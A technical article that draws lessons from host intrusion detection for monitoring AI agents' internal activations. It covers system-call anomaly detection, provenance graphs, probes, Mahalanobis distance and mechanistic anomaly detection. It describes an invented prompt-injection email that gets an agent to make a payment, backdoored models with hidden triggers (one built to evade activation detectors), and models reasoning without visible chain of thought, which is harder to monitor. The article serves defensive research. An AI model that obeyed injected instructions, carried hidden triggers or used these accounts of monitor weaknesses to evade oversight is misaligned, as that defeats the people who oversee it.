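# Lessons from host intrusion detection for monitoring the internals of AI agents

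## What host intrusion detectors and activation monitors watch

A host intrusion detector is software that looks for attacks in records of what programs do on one computer, such as which files they open and which network connections they make. It raises an alarm when the activity looks like an intruder's. Security engineers have worked on such detectors since the 1980s. An activation monitor is a newer tool that reads the numbers a language model computes while it runs, and raises an alarm when they resemble the numbers that accompany an attack or some other misbehaviour. One important use is monitoring agents, which are language models that act in several steps by calling tools such as a browser, a shell or an email account.

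People who build activation monitors have to decide what counts as normal and how large a departure from it justifies an alarm. Host security has dealt with both problems for decades, so some of its experience should be useful, though it is not obvious how much. An opened file is a definite event, but a number inside a neural network means nothing until someone has worked out what it correlates with.

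### What a host detector reads

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to use the disk or the network. Each request to the kernel is a system call. On Linux, a program calls `openat` to open a file, `connect` to open a network connection and `execve` to start another program. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) argued for watching system calls because code on a disk is unlikely to hurt anything until it runs, and a running program does its damage through these calls.

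An audit log is a lasting record of events that matter for security. A typical entry gives the time, the process, the user account, the request and whether it succeeded. System calls are one source of entries. Detectors also read application logs and monitor changes to files and, on Windows, to the Registry, a database of system settings.

A network intrusion detector usually runs on a separate device through which traffic passes, and it inspects the traffic of many computers at once. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) describes the choice between host and network detectors as a trade-off between visibility and isolation. A detector on the host can observe processes in their context, but an intruder who controls the host can mislead it or switch it off. A network detector is much harder to interfere with but can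 observe little of what happens inside each machine. An activation monitor has a view like a host detector's but is somewhat better isolated, because the sender of a malicious email normally has no access to the server that runs the monitor. However, the sender does choose some of the text from which the model computes its activations.

According to the survey, every detector collects data, converts them into a list of numerical features and then decides whether the features indicate an attack. The two basic methods for deciding are rules and anomaly detection. A rule is a written condition that describes known bad behaviour, such as "a word processor has started a command shell", and triggers an alert when it is met. Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. It can catch new attacks that rules miss because nobody has described them yet, but it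 gives more false alarms than rules do, because harmless activity is often new as well.

### From audit trails to endpoint detection

The idea of learning a user's habits from logs goes back to a consulting report, *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (Anderson, 1980). Anderson studied a customer whose audit trails came from accounting records kept for billing. He proposed using these records to establish "normal" ranges for each user's hours of work, job length, volume of data read, and programs and files used. Someone using a stolen password would then show up as extra use outside those ranges.

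Anderson acknowledged two cases where this could fail. An employee who misuses authorized access may leave no abnormal trace unless the amount of misuse is large. A "clandestine" user who seizes control of the operating system can work below the level at which the machine records anything. Both cases have counterparts in agent monitoring, and the parallel is closer for misused access.

Automatic real-time detection followed within a few years. Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues credit Dorothy Denning and Peter Neumann with the first such system, which they built in 1985 using rules written by experts. IDES, an early detector that grew out of this line of work, combined rules with statistical profiles of users.

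Forrest and colleagues then studied programs instead of users. They recorded the system calls of privileged Unix programs, which run with full rights over the machine, and tested mainly on the mail program sendmail. Such a program does a limited range of things in much the same way from week to week, so its normal behaviour is easier to define than a person's. They acknowledged that a detector of this sort will struggle to notice an intruder who logs in with somebody else's valid password.

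Provenance-based detectors use a graph of processes, files and network connections, joined by the system events between them. With this graph, an analyst can trace where a suspicious file came from and what happened to it afterwards, which a list of one program's system calls does not show. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (2018) proposed finding intrusions by analysing such graphs for a whole system, and noted that formal study of the graphs had hardly begun, although such records had existed for almost a decade.

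The corresponding commercial products are called endpoint detection and response (EDR) tools. They collect events from an organisation's laptops and servers and let its security staff investigate and contain what they find. Researchers had put much of their effort into anomaly detection, while Glass-Vanderlan and colleagues observed in 2018 that security teams relied on rules and on people reading logs. Academic and commercial work had converged by the time *Are we there yet?* (2023) examined provenance-based EDR tools from an industrial viewpoint.

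### How an agent runs

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. This produces only text, so to make an agent, developers put an ordinary program around the model. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the client. The client sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with an answer or with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The client runs the tool, adds the result to the sequence and sends everything back to the model, repeating until the task is done.

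The client, not the model, makes a tool's system calls, acting on text the model outputs. Whatever the tool returns enters the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material the agent reads, to get it to do something the user did not request. Nothing in a token's form marks it as an order from the user or a quotation from a web page, so the model has to infer this from context and can get it wrong.

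Inside the model, the tokens pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer the model holds an activation for each token, a list of numbers that is typically thousands of entries long in a large model. Each layer reads the activations from the layer below and revises them. The only part of a standard layer that moves information from one token to another is attention, which weights earlier tokens when it computes the representation of the current one. For the current token *i*, the weight on token *j* is

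weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

where *q* and *k* are shorter lists, each of length *d*, that the layer computes from the activations of the two tokens. The sum in the denominator runs over token *i* and all the tokens before it, so the weights add up to one. A layer does this many times in parallel with different *q* and *k*, and each of these copies is an attention head.

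### One injected email, two records

Suppose a user asks an agent to list the invoices due this week. The agent searches the mailbox and opens several emails. A sentence near the end of one email claims that the user has already approved a payment to a certain account and asks the agent to send it now. The agent calls the payment tool. This case combines parts of two examples from Zhang and colleagues, in which a web page asks an agent to call a payment tool and an email asks it to delete a folder.

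Assume also that the client runs on one computer and the model on another company's server, as is common. The two records then look like this.

| Step | System calls on the client's computer | Readable inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The client fetches the email | A connection to the mail server; incoming data | Nothing yet |
| The model reads the email | A connection to the model's server; outgoing data | An activation at every layer for each token of the email, including the injected sentence |
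| The model writes the payment call | Incoming data from the model's server | Activations for the tokens of the call; attention weights from those tokens back to the email and to the user's request |
| The client makes the payment | A connection to the payment service; outgoing data | Nothing until the result comes back as new tokens |

The two columns hardly overlap. The operating system records the acts at the start and end, but the steps between them appear there only as traffic to and from a server, normally encrypted. The activations cover those middle steps, so an alarm at the second or third step can stop the client before any money moves.

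If the user had instead asked the agent to pay the invoice in that email, the client would make the same connections in the same order. A host detector could hardly tell the two runs apart from the system calls alone. This is the same problem as Anderson's case of the authorised user, because in both runs the agent uses a payment tool it has permission to use. A detector that had never seen this agent make a payment might flag both runs, and it would be wrong about the one the user requested.

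The internal record is more promising here, but a high attention weight from the payment call to the email proves little, since the agent has to copy the account number from the email in the honest run too. A useful monitor has to find a narrower pattern, one that appears when the model treats a sentence in the email as an order but not when it only uses the email as information. Developers can only establish by experiment whether a given model has such a pattern, and in which layer.

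A third record, between these two, is the client's log of the texts and tool calls it has handled, which includes the injected sentence as plain text. Zhang and colleagues recommend searching such logs for commands where only data belong, and that may be enough to catch a crude attack. But the log alone cannot show how the model interpreted the sentence, and an attacker can word an order so that it reads like a remark.

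### From an activation to an alarm

The usual instrument for finding a pattern in activations is a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from them. A linear probe is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

s = w · h + b

The function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts *s* into a score between 0 and 1. For example, with a toy activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1) and b = −1.5, *s* is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1.1 and the score is 0.75.

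To find the weights, a developer runs the model on many texts with known labels. Here, the texts are runs in which the agent either obeyed an injected instruction or did not. The developer stores the activations and fits *w* and *b* to separate the two groups as well as possible, which does not change the model. In use, the probe scores each token, and the developer has to choose how to combine the scores for a whole run, for instance by taking the highest or the average.

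An activation monitor combines a probe, which produces a score, with a threshold that someone sets to determine which scores raise an alarm. Four quantities describe how well the monitor performs. The invented counts below assume 100,000 runs of an email agent that follows an injected instruction in 100 of them.

| | Agent followed an injection | Harmless run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
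| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks or misbehaviour, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate, which many papers call the true positive rate, is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, here 90 in 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 in 99,900, or 1%. The last two rates have different denominators, so more than nine in ten alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is 1%.

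The fourth quantity, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose three bad runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad run has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Here, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three bad runs with no false alarms, while a threshold of 0.35 catches all three but flags one of the four harmless runs. An operator can't use AUROC to choose between these thresholds, because it is the same for both.

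### Why look inside models now

Until recently, developers had a more convenient way to follow an agent between its reading and its acting. They could read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes the now common arrangement in which a second language model reviews the agent's tool calls, its chain of thought or both. Reading text takes less work than interpreting activations, and a person can check the result.

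There was also a theoretical reason to trust the method. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued that in a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, any sufficiently long series of dependent reasoning steps has to pass through the written text at some point. A model has a limited number of layers, and each layer can build only on the ones below it. To carry a calculation further, the model must write something down and read it back, so hard tasks should leave a trace in the text.

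This protection depends on how hard a task must be before a model needs to write out its reasoning, and that threshold has risen. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the test, models had to answer mathematics problems without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how difficult the problems are for people, not measurements of how long the models took.

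The theoretical argument still holds, since there is a limit. But a capable student can do a good deal of planning in 40 minutes, and the limit will probably keep rising. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models that predict text better also reason better without writing, so this ability grows with the general improvement that developers seek. The study also lists activations, along with actions, as another place a monitor can look.

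Obeying the one sentence in the injected email takes only simple reasoning, so an agent could go from the email to the payment call without writing any explanation. The model still has to compute activations for every token it reads or writes, so some record always exists. Kernel developers defined and documented each system call, but nobody designed activations to be read, so researchers have to infer what they mean, and do so again for each model.

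## Learning normal behaviour from system calls and from activations

The simplest way to learn a program's normal behaviour is to list the short patterns in its system calls. A monitor can then count how many patterns in a later run are missing from the list.

### Counting unfamiliar windows

Forrest and colleagues built their detector on this idea. It records a program's system calls in order and slides a window of fixed length along them, one call at a time. Every pattern that appears during normal use goes into a database, and the detector checks later runs against it.

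Suppose the window is three calls long and a normal run consists of open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, close. (The call `mmap` makes a file's contents available in memory.) This run contains five windows, and all five go into the database. A later run makes the calls open, read, mmap, open, read, close, which gives four windows:

| Window in the later run | In the database? |
|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes |
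| read, mmap, open | No |
| mmap, open, read | Yes |
| open, read, close | Yes |

One window in four is new, a mismatch rate of 25%.

The 1996 version stored only which call followed which at each distance within the window. In the example, one of the nine pairs is a mismatch, because `open` had not appeared two places after `read` before. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, stored whole windows instead, which separated normal runs from intrusions better.

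Forrest and colleagues trained the detector on sendmail's normal behaviour by sending the program 112 specially written messages, including very long, forwarded and bounced ones. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls but, with a window of six calls, only about 1,500 different pairs of calls. Almost no new pairs appeared after the first 3,000 calls.

Roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs in ordinary runs of other programs were missing from this database. For successful attacks on sendmail, the share was only 0.3% to 4.2%, because sendmail mostly does its usual work during an attack. A detector therefore has to find a few odd events in a long, ordinary record. These events tend to come in bursts, so later versions counted the mismatches among the last 20 windows instead of averaging over the whole run.

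### Do richer models do better?

A list of windows ignores how often each window occurs and anything that happened more than a few calls ago. Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999), in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, tested whether this matters by comparing the plain list with three other methods on the same programs. One used the same list but also counted windows as mismatches if they made up less than 0.001% of the training data. Another used RIPPER, a program that learns compact rules for predicting the next call from the ones before it. The third and most powerful was a hidden Markov model, which represents a program as moving between unobserved states, each with its own probabilities for which call the program makes and which state it enters next.

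With suitable thresholds, RIPPER caught 95.3% of the intrusions on average and each of the other methods caught 96.9%. The hidden Markov model was the most accurate overall, and it generalised better in some cases. For example, if a program had repeated a call once, three times and four times in training, the hidden Markov model would probably accept two repetitions, while the list of windows would flag them. However, the hidden Markov model took about two months to train on the largest data set, while the others took a few hours each.

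The frequency threshold made the results worse. A few patterns can account for most of a trace, as when the screen locker xlock keeps repeating the same five calls. Other harmless windows then look rare.

Results depended more on the program being monitored than on the method. The false positive rate of a single method varied by orders of magnitude between programs, and it was worst for sendmail and for one of two sets of printing data. Warrender and colleagues concluded that the choice of data to monitor matters more than the choice of model. Work on activation monitors has produced a very similar result.

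### Models from code, and call arguments

A detector trained on examples learns only the behaviour that occurred during training, however good its model is. If a program has an error routine that runs once a year, the detector will probably raise a false alarm the first time the routine runs. A model derived from the program's code avoids this. An analysis tool follows every path through the code and works out which calls can come after which, so the model includes the error routine even if nobody has seen it run. Such a model also needs no training period. But code usually permits far more than the program does in practice, and the detector will miss an attack that stays within what the code permits.

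Forrest and colleagues deliberately ignored the arguments of system calls, so their detector treats opening a mail queue and opening the password file as the same event. They contrasted this with work by Fink, Levitt and Ko, who wrote formal specifications of both the calls and the parameters that a privileged program may use. A detector that checks arguments can flag a familiar sequence of calls that accesses the wrong file. But file names and network addresses vary much more than the order of calls, so a detector that learns arguments from examples has to learn a looser description, such as a permitted directory, or it will flag every new file.

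Only the second of these improvements has a close equivalent for agents, since a monitor can check the arguments of a tool call. But nobody can derive a useful list of permitted activations from a language model's code, because the code only specifies the arithmetic done with the weights. The model's behaviour comes from the weights, which are learned in training, and the model accepts any text as input.

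### Why this worked for system calls

Forrest and colleagues assumed that the short-range order of system calls would be consistent in normal operation, because a program's code does not change and the calls sit at fixed places in it. They also assumed that an intrusion would produce some unusual short sequences. The first assumption held because each database covered one program with narrow, repetitive behaviour.

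The set of possible events was also fixed. The Unix systems in the study had about 180 system calls, which a new program could combine in new ways but not add to.

The training period was also clean. Forrest and colleagues wrote the messages themselves and knew that none contained an attack. Hofmeyr and colleagues also collected traces from live use, which are more realistic, but someone has to establish that no intruder was active during collection. Otherwise, the detector stores the intruder's windows as normal and raises no alarm when they recur. Detectors that learn from provenance graphs also need a clean training period. Even a clean baseline goes out of date as software and users change.

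### Measuring distance between activations

A detector for system calls can look up each window of calls in the database. Anomaly detection on activations instead measures distance from normal activations, because two different texts almost never produce identical activations and a search for exact matches would flag nearly everything.

The usual method begins with runs that the developer trusts. The developer collects one activation *h* from each run, often at the last token, and computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. The score for a new activation is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

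D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance rescaled by how much variation is normal in each direction. For example, a toy activation might consist of two unrelated numbers, both with a mean of 0 and with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The activations (2, 0) and (0, 2) are the same ordinary distance from the mean, but the first has a Mahalanobis distance of 2/2 = 1, which is unremarkable, and the second has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4. The developer then picks a threshold, for instance the distance that only 1% of a separate set of trusted runs exceed.

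With 4,096 numbers per activation, Σ has more than eight million distinct entries, and if it is estimated from 4,096 or fewer trusted examples, it has no inverse. A common shortcut is to ignore the correlations and divide each number's deviation by its own standard deviation. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this shortcut to the change in the activation from each layer to the next and combines the scores from all layers. It covers every layer because the signs of a planted behaviour appeared in the middle layers of one model family and the late layers of another.

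Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much the Mahalanobis distance improves detection by an ordinary safety classifier. They trained their own classifiers after removing seven kinds of misbehaviour from the data, so that these would be new at test time. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifier alone detected 38.8% of the misbehaviour on average. Adding the distance, computed from the classifier's own activations, raised this to 44.8%.

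Results varied widely around the average. Detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, rose from 46.3% to 64.7%. For conversations in which an assistant secretly used tools, the kind closest to agent monitoring, it rose only from 2.8% to 8.5%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can lose distinctions that did not matter in its training, in which case the distance cannot recover them.

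### Detecting an unusual mechanism

A large distance from normal activations may only mean that the input is unusual. Mechanistic anomaly detection has the more ambitious aim of flagging outputs the model produced through an unusual internal process, even when those outputs look fine.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) tests a detector on models trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when the name is Bob. The detector learns only from easy questions with Alice in the prompt, and then has to distinguish hard questions with Bob from hard questions with Alice.

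Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector could do well here by recognising the name Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 of each kind and tested on names the detector had not seen. Detection became much harder on many tasks and easier on almost none. The Mahalanobis distance then had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the average AUROC over all detectors was about 0.9 or higher for each arithmetic task but 0.53, close to guessing, for judging the sentiment of a text.

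Of the many detectors tested, those that used activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those of a quite different method that compares each activation with its nearest neighbours. As with system calls, a more sophisticated model of the same data made little difference. Detectors that instead used estimates of how much each part of the network affected the answer agreed less with the rest, although they performed worse overall.

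The most recent results come from a method that does not use activations at all. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slightly altered copies of the model by adding small random changes to its weights. For each copy they measure the loss, a number that is high when the copy finds an answer improbable, on a set of trusted examples and on the original model's answer to the new input. If two inputs depend on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together from copy to copy. The score for a new input *x* with answer *y* is the average correlation with the *n* trusted examples:

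score(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(loss of trusted example i, loss of y given x)

A low score means that nothing in the trusted set accounts for how the model reached its answer.

They tested this on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. In the simple case the trigger was a fixed tag. In the harder case the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. The AUROCs, after the longest training in each case, were:

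| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, fixed tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed tag | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, user's profession | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The last row is impressive because a trigger that depends on meaning is closer to how an agent might go wrong in practice. However, the researchers planted the behaviours in small models and did not test long agent runs. The method also needs repeated passes through altered copies of the model, while the Mahalanobis distance needs a single pass through the original. Keenan and colleagues propose first using an activation monitor that takes little compute, then applying their method only to what it flags.

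### The three conditions in a general-purpose agent

A general-purpose agent may book a flight and then fix a program, so much of what it does will be harmless but far from the training runs. Feng and colleagues tested the effect of such unfamiliar behaviour by translating harmless conversations into Swahili. The safety classifier alone flagged none of them, but adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 98.4%. Including 20 Swahili conversations in the data used to compute the distance cut the rate to 7.6%, with no loss in detecting misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but someone had to notice that Swahili was missing. With sendmail, researchers could tell that training had covered enough when the database stopped growing, but a general-purpose agent may never reach such a plateau.

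The vocabulary is not fixed either, because users and developers keep connecting agents to new tools. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied this problem in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, using detectors that read an agent's tool calls. They trained the detectors on labelled attacks as well as harmless runs, but new tools are a problem whether or not a detector learns from attacks. One detector was a neural network that read the sequence of tool names. When every tool had appeared in training, its AUROC was 0.936 and its false positive rate was 4.5%. When they masked all the tool names, the AUROC fell to 0.674 and the false positive rate rose to 73.7%. The network represented every unknown tool by a single input that had never occurred in training, so its response to that input was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training kept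 the false positive rate at 7% or below, although the AUROC still fell to 0.794.

An activation monitor avoids the crudest form of this problem, because a new tool's name is made of ordinary tokens and the model computes an activation of the usual length for each one. But the monitor's threshold would probably still be unreliable when tools are new. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that converts the text of each step into a fixed-length list of numbers, the closest thing in their study to an activation. In areas of work with entirely new tools, its AUROC stayed above 0.9, partly because the synthetic test data contained telltale wording. At its threshold, however, the false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three areas, and the detection rate fell to 34.5% and 62% in the other two.

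A clean training period is the hardest condition to meet. A developer can check that an agent did nothing harmful in its training runs, but cannot easily check why the model acted as it did. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires trusting the mechanisms behind the trusted examples as well as the outputs. They found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the same backdoor trigger. A model that regularly misbehaves in a way reviewers overlook is a worse case, because the misbehaviour becomes part of the baseline and measuring distance from the baseline will not reveal it.

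A monitor trained only on harmless runs may also fail under attack. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on such runs to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong. These were ordinary probes trained on labelled errors, not anomaly detectors. On the model Qwen2.5-14B, the AUROC was about 0.70 both in harmless runs and under prompt injection. Under another attack, system override, it was 0.43, so the probe tended to rate correct calls as riskier than wrong ones. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty about the tokens of the call reached 0.76. The other two models showed smaller drops, and a developer could not have predicted from the harmless runs which model would have the problem.

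### Confining the agent to one task

A company could try to restore the three conditions by giving its agent a narrower job. Suppose the agent from the earlier example may only search a mailbox, open emails and pay invoices. The vocabulary is then three tools, and their order will soon become repetitive. The developer can also write test emails for a clean training period, much as Forrest and colleagues did for sendmail.

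Restricting the tools may matter more than restricting the task. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their detectors on unseen tasks that used familiar tools, they found no clear change in performance. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) takes confinement further by blocking any action that is inconsistent with known legitimate runs. It also records where each argument of a tool call came from, which is more informative than the arguments alone, which early host detectors left out. This record separates an account number that the user typed from one that arrived in an email. But a legitimate invoice payment also takes its account number from an email, as in the earlier example, so the record may not distinguish it from an injected payment.

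Confinement helps less with activations than with system calls. Anybody could write the messages that sendmail handled, but Forrest and colleagues found that a message's content had little or no effect on sendmail's system calls. A language model's activations, however, depend on every word it reads. An invoice agent will receive emails in unfamiliar languages and styles, which will shift its activations even when its actions stay the same.

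Johnston and colleagues trained each quirky model on a single type of question. With tasks this narrow, detection was very good for arithmetic but not for sentiment on Llama, even though the model had clearly learned to apply the faulty rule. Keenan and colleagues report that functional attribution can separate the two ways of answering in quirky models, so a different kind of evidence may help where a narrower task does not. A developer who confines an agent to a narrow task still has to test whether the misbehaviour stands out from that agent's normal activity.

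### Adversaries who know the detector

All of these methods assume that harmful activity looks different from normal activity. An intruder who knows how a host detector defines normal can design an attack whose system calls look normal. Similarly, an adversary who knows that a monitor reads activations can cause harmful behaviour while the activations look normal.

A detector that raises no alarm is therefore weaker evidence of safety when an adversary has had the chance to study it. One of the models Keenan and colleagues tested had a backdoor designed to evade activation detectors, and on that model the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.66. Their own method scored 1.00, but the backdoor was not designed to evade it. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal agents and found only one that tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

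## How provenance graphs join processes, files and network connections

Forrest and colleagues kept a separate database of normal calls for each program, so their detector could not connect what one program did with what another did next. Many attacks pass through several programs, and each step can look ordinary by itself. A provenance graph links the steps through the processes, files and network connections they share.

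### From audit records to a graph

The raw records usually come from the operating system's logging tools, such as Linux Audit or Event Tracing for Windows. *Threat detection and investigation with system-level provenance graphs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reduces each record to four parts: a subject that acts, an object it acts on, a time and an operation. The subject is normally a process, and the object may be a file, another process or a socket (a program's end of a network connection). Subjects and objects become the nodes of the graph, and each record becomes an edge between its subject and its object.

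Only a few kinds of event go into the graph. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) uses nine: a process can start, close or clone another process, read, write, open or execute a file, and send or receive data through a socket. PIDSMaker, an open-source framework for building detectors that use these graphs, has ten because it separates different calls for sending and receiving.

In the following invented example, a browser downloads a program called `update`, and a shell runs it as process 530. The new process reads the password file and then contacts an outside address.

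| No. | Time | Record | Direction of flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | The browser receives data from 203.0.113.5 | 203.0.113.5 → browser |
| 2 | 10:01 | The browser writes `update` | browser → `update` |
| 3 | 10:07 | A shell starts process 530 | shell → 530 |
| 4 | 10:07 | Process 530 executes `update` | `update` → 530 |
| 5 | 10:08 | Process 530 reads the password file | password file → 530 |
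| 6 | 10:09 | Process 530 sends data to 198.51.100.7 | 530 → 198.51.100.7 |
| 7 | 10:10 | Process 530 writes `.profile`, a list of commands that run at login | 530 → `.profile` |
| 8 | 10:20 | A password tool writes the password file | password tool → password file |
| 9 | 09:00 the next day | A login shell reads `.profile` | `.profile` → login shell |

The last column shows the direction in which data or control moves, which tracing depends on. For example, a process initiates a file read, but the data moves from the file to the process.

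Li and colleagues define a causal dependency between two events as follows. If the first event runs from node u₁ to node v₁ at time t₁, and the second from u₂ to v₂ at time t₂, the second depends on the first when

v₁ = u₂ and t₁ < t₂

In other words, the first event has to end at the node where the second begins, and it has to happen earlier.

An analyst who notices the connection in event 6 can trace backward from it. Events 3, 4 and 5 all lead into process 530 before 10:09. Event 4 leads back to `update`, which the browser wrote in event 2 after receiving data from 203.0.113.5 in event 1. Event 1 is therefore the likely origin of the attack. The trace leaves out event 8 because a change to the password file at 10:20 cannot have affected what the process read at 10:08.

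Tracing forward from `update` shows the consequences. The file leads to process 530, and from there to the outside address and to `.profile`. The login shell read `.profile` the next morning, so the attacker's code may have run again. An analyst who only traced backward from the connection would have missed the link to `.profile` and might have declared the machine clean after deleting `update`.

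A flat log contains the same nine records, scattered among thousands of unrelated ones. Searching it for 198.51.100.7 finds event 6, which does not mention the browser or the download. *SoK* (Inam, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how investigators used to recover the links with long series of database queries, which was tedious and error-prone.

The difference is greater in a realistic case. Cheng and colleagues used data from an attack that DARPA, the US defence research agency, simulated on a test network. The attacker exploited a flaw in Firefox to save a program, ran it with full rights over the machine and used it to fetch two more. A few days later, one of those two injected code into the mail program, which then scanned the network for other computers. Of 32.4 million recorded events, about 3,119 belonged to the attack. Cheng and colleagues reduced the graph to a summary of 20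 nodes and 29 edges that covered most of the attack, though it left out a few of the attacker's steps and included some activity that is not in DARPA's account.

### Dependence explosion

A path through the graph shows only that one event could have influenced another. Li and colleagues warn that two events can meet their definition even if no data passed between them.

This becomes a serious problem with programs that run for a long time. Suppose the browser has been open since the morning and has received data from 300 sites before it writes `update`. The kernel does not record what happens inside the browser, so the graph must link everything the browser writes to everything it received earlier. The backward trace now leads to 300 addresses instead of one. If the browser saves 40 files that day, the graph may contain up to 12,000 links between sites and files, nearly all of them false.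 The false links spread when other programs open the files, and this growth is called dependence explosion. *OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with the log of a single Firefox process that reads from one address after another and saves downloads in between.

An agent's client has the same problem. If it fetches 20 emails and then makes a payment, a graph of its system calls connects the payment to all 20 and cannot show which one contained the instruction. In the browser case, better records can remove the links to most of the 300 sites, because those sites had no effect on `update`. In a language model, however, any earlier token can affect a later one, so many of the links are real but weak, and an investigator has to measure the strength of each.

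The remedies for ordinary programs differ in how closely they follow data inside a process. This table is based on a comparison by Li and colleagues.

| Approach | How it narrows the links | Running cost | Accuracy | Extra requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System events only | It does not | Low | Low | None |
| Execution partitioning | Divides a process's activity into separate units of work | Low | Medium | Changes to the program |
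| Causality inference | Infers which inputs led to which outputs | Medium | Medium | Training, or running the program twice |
| Taint analysis | Labels data and follows the labels through the program | High | High | A special tracking framework |

Li and colleagues put the overhead of the more fine-grained techniques at 2 to 10 times, which is too much for most machines in daily use. Execution partitioning adds less overhead. It divides a program's run into units, relying on the fact that many programs repeat a main loop. A web server, for example, waits for a request, handles it and returns to waiting. Inam and colleagues describe how BEEP finds this loop by observing training runs, then modifies the program to record the start of each unit. Each output then depends only on the inputs in its own unit.

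Some programs have no such loop. Another system, MPI, can divide a browser's activity by tab, but someone has to mark the relevant data structures in the source code. Partitioning could also remove a real link, for instance when a page in one tab leaves data in memory that another tab uses later.

Other systems postpone the detailed analysis. They run the whole computer as a virtual machine and record enough to replay it instruction by instruction. Analysts can later extract as much detail as they need for just the period they are investigating. Similarly, a developer who has kept a language model's tokens and weights can recompute its activations.

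*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) merges repeated edges that have the same source, destination and operation within a sliding time window, and presents this as a remedy for dependence explosion. Merging makes the graph much smaller, but the browser in the example would still have links to all 300 sites, so it reduces the volume of data more than the number of false causes.

### Deciding what counts as the same thing

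Two records can be joined only if they share an identifier for the same process, file or connection. Every entity in the DARPA data has a unique identifier. Real logs often lack these identifiers, so whoever builds the graph has to choose how to construct them from fields such as the file path and process number. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied the effects of this choice while testing five detectors on data from commercial security services.

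A graph can identify a process by the path of its program alone. All runs of the shell on a machine then become one node, linked to every script that anyone has run, which brings back dependence explosion. Adding the process ID keeps the runs separate, but a program that runs thousands of times becomes thousands of nodes, and an analyst could spend a long time rediscovering the same few programs. In a real attack that used cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency, the detector NodLink correctly flagged 27,329 nodes, which corresponded to only 112 distinct entities.

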